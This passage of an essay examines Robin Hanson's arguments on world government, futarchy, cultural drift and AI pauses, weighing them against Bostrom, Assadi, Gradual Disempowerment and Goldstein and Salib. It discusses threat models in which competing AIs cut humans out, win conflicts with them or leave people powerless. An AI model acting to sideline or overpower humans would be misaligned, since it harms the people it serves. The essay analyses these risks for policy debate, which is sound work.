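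Readers of Overcoming Bias have questioned both trends. One thought that the United Nations, NATO and the European Union were all getting weaker. Another doubted that anyone would want to make a slow, costly and dangerous trip to another star, given that people haven't even settled the deep ocean. If the second reader is right, people could stay on Earth without any government forbidding them to leave. But half a billion years is a long time for nobody to want to go, and if many people ever want to leave but none do, a ban is the better explanation.

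Hanson offered some reassurance in his review of MacAskill, predicting that any power ruling Earth would face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. By his later figures, that competition would come about half a billion years too late.

### Competent government with a bad goal

Hanson used to take some reassurance from the incompetence of large governments. In *World Government*, a post from around 2010, he predicted that the first attempt at a world government would over-reach and end badly, with many people vowing "never again". His own best-known invention, futarchy, could weaken that reassurance. Voters would set measurable goals, and betting markets would choose the policies that traders expect to meet them. Hanson hopes futarchy would govern much better than existing systems, and he admits that it might therefore lead to larger states or even a world government.

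By June 2026 Hanson had described the worst case in *Beware Competent World Govt* on Overcoming Bias. A futarchy covering much of the world might save civilization if its goal were some widely shared achievement that a collapse would prevent. But if its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might be very good at preventing rivals from arising while cultural drift led a comfortable population to shrink towards extinction.

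In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson argues that places with good goals would thrive under futarchy and places with bad goals would decline faster, which would favour good goals in the long run. But this requires many places with different goals, and a single world futarchy would have only one chance to choose good goals.

Futarchy's capacity for reform doesn't solve this problem either. In *A Virtuous Governance Cycle*, Hanson argues that futarchy would readily replace itself with a better system, as long as the new one kept the same measures of success. A futarchy with a bad goal would therefore keep getting better at pursuing it. Voters could choose another goal, but if the current goal were self-preservation, the markets might favor taking that choice away from them.

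Hanson nevertheless wants competent government, because he has no better cure for cultural drift. In *The End Of Culture* (July 2026) he rejects a return to poverty or a world split into isolated units as "terrible or infeasible", and proposes "deliberate steering" instead. People would have to adopt better forms of government, value adaptive success more than they do now, and learn to manage culture, perhaps starting with companies. He thinks the change in values would be the hardest. Markets could estimate the future success of small groups, and leaders would earn rewards when their group's estimate rose and lose their jobs when it fell. Large groups could aim to hasten a milestone that a collapse would delay, such as a million people living in space.

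None of this requires a world government at the start. A firm or a town could try it alone, and others might copy it if it prospered. But Hanson thinks such copying is now too slow to keep a merged world culture healthy. If he is right, a few successful towns won't be enough, and steering the whole culture would take the kind of authority or very broad agreement he fears. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, written the same week, he accepts that better governance could speed up either free expansion or a closed Earth, depending on the values that direct it.

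One of Hanson's proposals needs much less coordination. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes people will let capitalism run most of the AI world, so that competition between firms selects adaptive AI cultures. Laws that tied AIs to human culture or protected them from the market would prevent this. A reader replied that the most obvious adaptation for such AIs would be to cut humans out. The proposal avoids a central power by giving up much of the control over AI that Hanson's opponents want most.

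### Can a decaying culture rule for half a billion years?

The strongest objection to Hanson's closed-Earth scenario comes from his own theory that cultures decay when nothing challenges them. This theory conflicts with his fear of a government that would last for half a billion years without challengers. When a reader pointed out the contradiction, Hanson agreed that culture probably decays without competition, but answered that a stable, restrictive government might appear only after civilization had risen and fallen many times.

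This removes the contradiction. Governments that decay give way to others, and sooner or later one may arise that doesn't decay. If each civilization took 5,000 years to rise and fall, half a billion years would leave room for 100,000 of them. Even if only one in 10,000 produced a lasting government, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should eventually end up in one.

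But Hanson's argument still requires a government that can avoid decay. For an even chance of lasting half a billion years, its annual risk of collapse could be no more than about 1 in 720 million. No human institution has come close to that. The error-correcting AIs described in *AGI and Lock-in* might achieve it, but then Hanson would have to drop much of his 2022 doubt that immortal machines could keep their values stable.

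The many rises and falls also give colonists many chances to leave. Suppose each civilization has a 1% chance of producing a permanent government and a 1% chance of sending out free settlers first. Either outcome ends the cycle, so the cycle is equally likely to end in either way. If free settlers were ten times as likely as a permanent government, the chance of a closed Earth would fall to 1 in 11. Hanson's reply shows that a lasting government could eventually appear, but it must also usually appear before the first free ships leave if it is to be a large part of the filter. He doesn't estimate how often it would.

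## Whether competition is safer than a singleton or an AI pause

Hanson's opponents can share all his fears about a central power and still want one, because they fear what would happen without it. Bostrom gave the main reason in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*. Uncontrolled competition rewards whatever helps its bearers win, so it can slowly remove things everyone values. Suppose workers who never stop to listen to music earn slightly more, and spend the extra money on training others like themselves. Music could die out even though nobody wanted it to. A country that protected its musicians would fall behind its neighbours, whereas a power with no rivals could protect them without that risk.

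### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the spread of farming. The same land fed more farmers than foragers, so when growing populations fought over land, the farmers usually won. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided on it.

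Assadi thinks a world government could prevent such a future by banning practices that give an advantage in war or trade. Strong multilateral coordination could also prevent it, if separate powers agreed to avoid those practices and kept their word. So could a strong defensive advantage, because a community that nobody could conquer could live as it liked. The foragers had none of these protections, because no authority could forbid farming everywhere, scattered bands couldn't make a worldwide treaty, and a small band couldn't hold its land against a large village.

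If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least the chance that none of them comes about. Someone who thinks each condition is 50% likely, given that the earlier ones failed, must accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To get this minimum below 1%, they would have to think each condition about 79% likely. Assadi wants only to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. He doesn't say that such a future would be bad, and he warns that trying to prevent it might fail or create serious risks.

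Many countries today keep practices that put them at a disadvantage, which seems to count against this worry. For instance, they restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. Incomes may not be able to grow forever on fixed resources, and population growth could then push people back to subsistence. Technology also now changes too fast for selection to spread the institutions best suited to each stage, but selection would have time to do so if invention slowed down. Hanson blames this weak selection for cultural drift, while Assadi credits it with giving people some choice about how to live.

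AI could bring the pressure back much sooner. If people could copy and edit digital minds, the versions that worked best would multiply fastest. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, these minds lose conscious experience because it adds nothing to their output, and the economy keeps growing with nobody to enjoy it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary people could lose out in a similar way. They say economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people. Voters and shoppers steer these institutions deliberately, but the need for labour also protects people who never vote or boycott anything. Once AI can do nearly all the work, that protection disappears. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to a firm that doesn't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason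 to listen to its citizens. Even terrible regimes have depended on human labour, so they eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet basic human needs, but an automated regime might survive without meeting them.

Gradual disempowerment is a direct challenge to Hanson because it could happen in the decentralized world he prefers, without anyone seizing power. The argument assumes that AI keeps improving, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds throughout the literature on the subject. Hanson can't easily object to that assumption, since he also expects AIs to become very capable. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but they don't conclude that the world needs a singleton.

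### What competition might preserve

Hanson's general reply is that nothing lasts unless it helps its bearers last or comes with something else that does. People who want their descendants to keep honesty or music should therefore include it in an adaptive package, such as a way of life that also raises enough children and pays its bills. He regards the wish to restrain competition as a luxury. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he says that wealth, health and peace have let people drift back to the foragers' view that a community must coordinate to protect its shared values from dangerous competition.

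The package idea doesn't fully answer Bostrom, because competition also acts on the parts of a package. Suppose two groups start equal in size, and one falls behind by 0.1% a year because of the resources it devotes to music. Its rival would outnumber it by 2.7 to 1 after 1,000 years and by about 22,000 to 1 after 10,000. Music would survive in the long run only if it helped the group compete enough to offset those resources, or if nobody could keep the rest of the package without it.

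Assadi takes one of his scenarios from a 1998 paper by Hanson. In it, space settlers who use resources for anything except making more settlers gradually lose out to those who don't. The winners would be perfectly adaptive, but that doesn't make their world a good one. Hanson's argument shows only that values have to be adaptive to last. Someone could accept this and still prefer a good world that lasted a million years to a dreadful one that lasted a trillion.

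The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about what competition produces. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, he pointed out that plankton compete relentlessly in what looks like a uniform ocean, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others benefit by specializing against it. Competition also produced human values. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't, so friendship, kindness and anger at cheats were useful. Like Hanson, Millidge thinks freedom from selection mostly produces drift.

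Millidge expects competition among AIs to produce values we would recognize, but only if several conditions hold. There must be many agents with roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must also gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. Their ability to calculate must be limited too. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would benefit them. An AI that could work this out might cooperate without having anything we would call values. A singleton would destroy the balance of power, and very large gaps in ability between AIs could do the same.

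Even if AIs met all these conditions, people might not benefit, because the AIs would be roughly equal to one another while humans could be far weaker than any of them. Our own kindness evolved in much the way Millidge describes, but chickens have benefited little from it.

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that markets under democratic government can adapt to AI, as they adapted to industrialization, which Marx expected to end in crisis. They expect voters who lose their jobs to demand redistribution. With that money, people can remain the economy's main customers, so firms will keep making what people want.

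They also dispute the claim about states funded by AI taxes, which they trace to studies of oil states. In those countries, the government owns the oil and needs few citizens to sell it. If citizens own the AIs, the government still needs their cooperation to collect revenue. If one private company owned all the AIs, voters could elect leaders who would seize its wealth or regulate it.

This answer works only while elections decide who rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments have respected citizens partly because they needed their work, so democracy might weaken just when people most needed its protection. Goldstein and Salib accept that things could go very differently if the government owned a single dominant AI. They also think democracy would need new rules, because if every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest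 capping AIs' share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs reproduce, and writing such rules into constitutions.

### Keeping the competition open

Hanson's case for competition also depends on the competition continuing, and competitions sometimes end with a winner. Goldstein and Salib cite Standard Oil, which dominated the American oil business until the government broke it up. The government could do this because it was stronger than the company. No government has such power over the strongest states, and a firm whose AIs could defeat an army would be just as hard to break up.

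Hanson doubts that anyone will get so far ahead. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that most innovation has come in small steps, so the best AIs will have many rivals of similar ability. He adds that even a group able to seize everyone else's property has a reason not to, because one seizure makes another easier, and the group might be the next victim. Millidge similarly distinguishes being more powerful than any single rival from being more powerful than all rivals combined. A leader with only the first advantage would still have to bargain with the others.

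These checks don't require a central enforcer, but the weaker powers must act together in time. If those powers fail to do so, somebody has to enforce the rules on the strongest competitor. A body that could do this anywhere on Earth would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Hanson and Bostrom would then disagree mainly about how much it should control. Goldstein and Salib imagine a federation spread across space, with weaker rules at the levels that cover more territory, so that distant planets agree on little more than how to keep the peace. This would leave room for the variety Hanson wants, as long as the federation's top level didn't gradually gain more powers.

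They also offer a calculation that counts against a well-meaning takeover. Suppose a small group with good morals has a 20% chance of seizing power and creating a future half as good as the best possible one, and achieves nothing if it fails. On average, it would achieve 10% of the best possible value. A liberal order certain to achieve 45% would be much better, and even one certain to achieve 15% would be better. The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. Someone who thinks competition will eventually remove nearly everything of value would put the liberal order's figure below 10%.

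### Hanson's reasons for not waiting

An AI pause requires much less than a singleton, at least at first. Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that if people fear someone will build a machine that could kill everyone, they should at least consider not building it while they are unsure how dangerous it would be.

Six months earlier, in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) had argued against waiting. He concluded by comparing fear of AI with fear of immigrants and of young people who question tradition, in a passage that *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes. The comparison is an early version of his view that fear of AI is mostly fear of change.

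In May 2023, Hanson debated an AI pause with Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped create Skype and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The institute had organized an open letter, signed by more than 27,000 people, asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson*, Nick Gillespie describes Hanson's side as the view that worries about AI are overblown.

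Hanson's favourite cautionary example is nuclear energy. Reason's *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?*, which announced the debate, quotes his remark that the public fifty years earlier thought it could vividly see a nuclear future and "basically voted no". The remark comes from *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, where he worries that the world will vote to stop AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress ends.

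*Pause For Thought* draws a similar lesson from the American nuclear regulator, but oversimplifies in saying that it prevented major accidents by preventing new plants. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and dozens of reactors that utilities had already ordered opened after the regulator began work in 1975. New orders stopped in the late 1970s and didn't resume for about thirty years, but high costs and slower growth in demand for electricity also contributed, so it is hard to say how much growth public fear prevented. France and other countries kept building, which they couldn't have done under a global ban.

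In *This Time Is Always Different*, from around the middle of 2026, Hanson writes that regions that blocked big changes have done badly on average, so anyone who wants to block AI needs concrete reasons to think it unusually dangerous. He sees AIs as our descendants and thinks we should expect them to differ from us and win conflicts with us, as descendants do. He admits that they might kill us but doesn't expect it. He would use liability law to deter the worst outcomes and insurance to cover lost jobs. If AI suddenly took most jobs, the insurance he described in Quillette would pay from a worldwide portfolio of assets that AIs need, such as land, energy and hardware.

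The historical record is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. No earlier change killed everyone, but we couldn't have observed one that did. His regional comparisons mainly show that a place suffers when its neighbours adopt something useful and it doesn't, whereas during a global pause nobody would get ahead. Insurance also protects people only if AIs and their owners honour the contracts. Hanson himself wrote in 2023 that hopes of a peaceful retirement for older minds are "far from assured" if culture comes to change as much in a decade as it now would in a thousand years.

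In the 2026 post, Hanson also objects to pauses themselves. He argues that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. He also says he has never seen a committee with the power to hold back a change until it looked good and then allow it. In his view, such bodies have typically blocked changes indefinitely, and the powers needed to enforce a global pause seem "scary huge". Together with his earlier reply to Grace that a delay would matter little in the long run, these objections suggest that a short pause would achieve almost nothing and a long one would be dangerous.

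### Three kinds of pause

The dilemma applies more to some pauses than to others. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. In 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a much stronger proposal, which Hanson described in a Quillette essay as a complete and indefinite worldwide shutdown of AI research.

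| | Anthropic's delay | Limits agreed among labs | Worldwide shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | One firm's next model | The labs that agree | Everyone |
| **Duration** | At least six weeks | Until labs show adequate safeguards, then up to the next limit | Indefinite |
| **Enforcement** | The firm's own managers | The labs themselves, unless governments step in | Governments able to stop research anywhere |
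| **Who can end it** | The firm, at any time | The labs together, or any lab that leaves | Whoever controls the enforcement |

Anthropic's delay gives nobody new powers, and its rivals can carry on. The company is continuing smaller-scale research, so its staff can keep learning. Hanson's main remaining objection is that a delay changes little, and he seems to be right. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay is also the sort of local experiment that Hanson's theory recommends, and the firm would suffer most of the harm if caution proved a mistake.

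Limits among labs come closer to the committee Hanson distrusts, because somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. But a body that withholds approval can later grant it, as drug regulators do when trials satisfy them. Regulators judge one product at a time, though, while the labs would be judging a whole technology.

Governments can also end a halt quickly. One of Hanson's readers mentioned the US government's pause on the release of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, which lasted less than three weeks. The pause stopped one company's release while other companies kept working, so there was strong pressure to lift it.

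All of Hanson's objections apply to a worldwide shutdown. *AI pause will likely backfire*, part of an online debate about pauses, also warns that the global government needed to enforce a pause would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. But Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that a world government created soon probably wouldn't last. If he is right, a shutdown that began soon would be more likely to break down than to become permanent. The risk of it becoming permanent would grow if the government enforcing it became better at governing or kept some advanced AI for its own police.

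### How a temporary pause could last

A pause in AI development is likely to last if it can end only when someone meets an impossible standard. In 2023, Hanson complained that many people wanted a pause until AIs would always do exactly what we would have wanted, even when we couldn't say what that was. An authority waiting for proof might wait forever. A fixed expiry date would help, because supporters would have to win a vote to extend the pause. Without one, opponents would have to win a vote to end it, and the authority's staff would have a reason to resist because their jobs would depend on the pause.

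*Pause For Thought* describes a pause with a clearer end, lasting only until a country has set up a regulator. That country would restrict chip exports to others that didn't cooperate or create regulators of their own. But the regulators would remain after the pause, and they could block new models for decades, as Hanson thinks happened with nuclear plants.

Voluntary limits could also become compulsory. Labs that accepted them would lose business to firms that didn't, which would give those labs a reason to ask governments to impose the limits on every firm, first at home and then abroad.

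A worldwide limit would also become harder to enforce over time. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing power needed to build a dangerous model. The legal limit would then have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years to keep the same models out of reach. Inspectors would start with a few dozen giant data centres and end up monitoring ordinary offices. The pause would by then have created many of the institutions of a world government, although nobody had voted for one.
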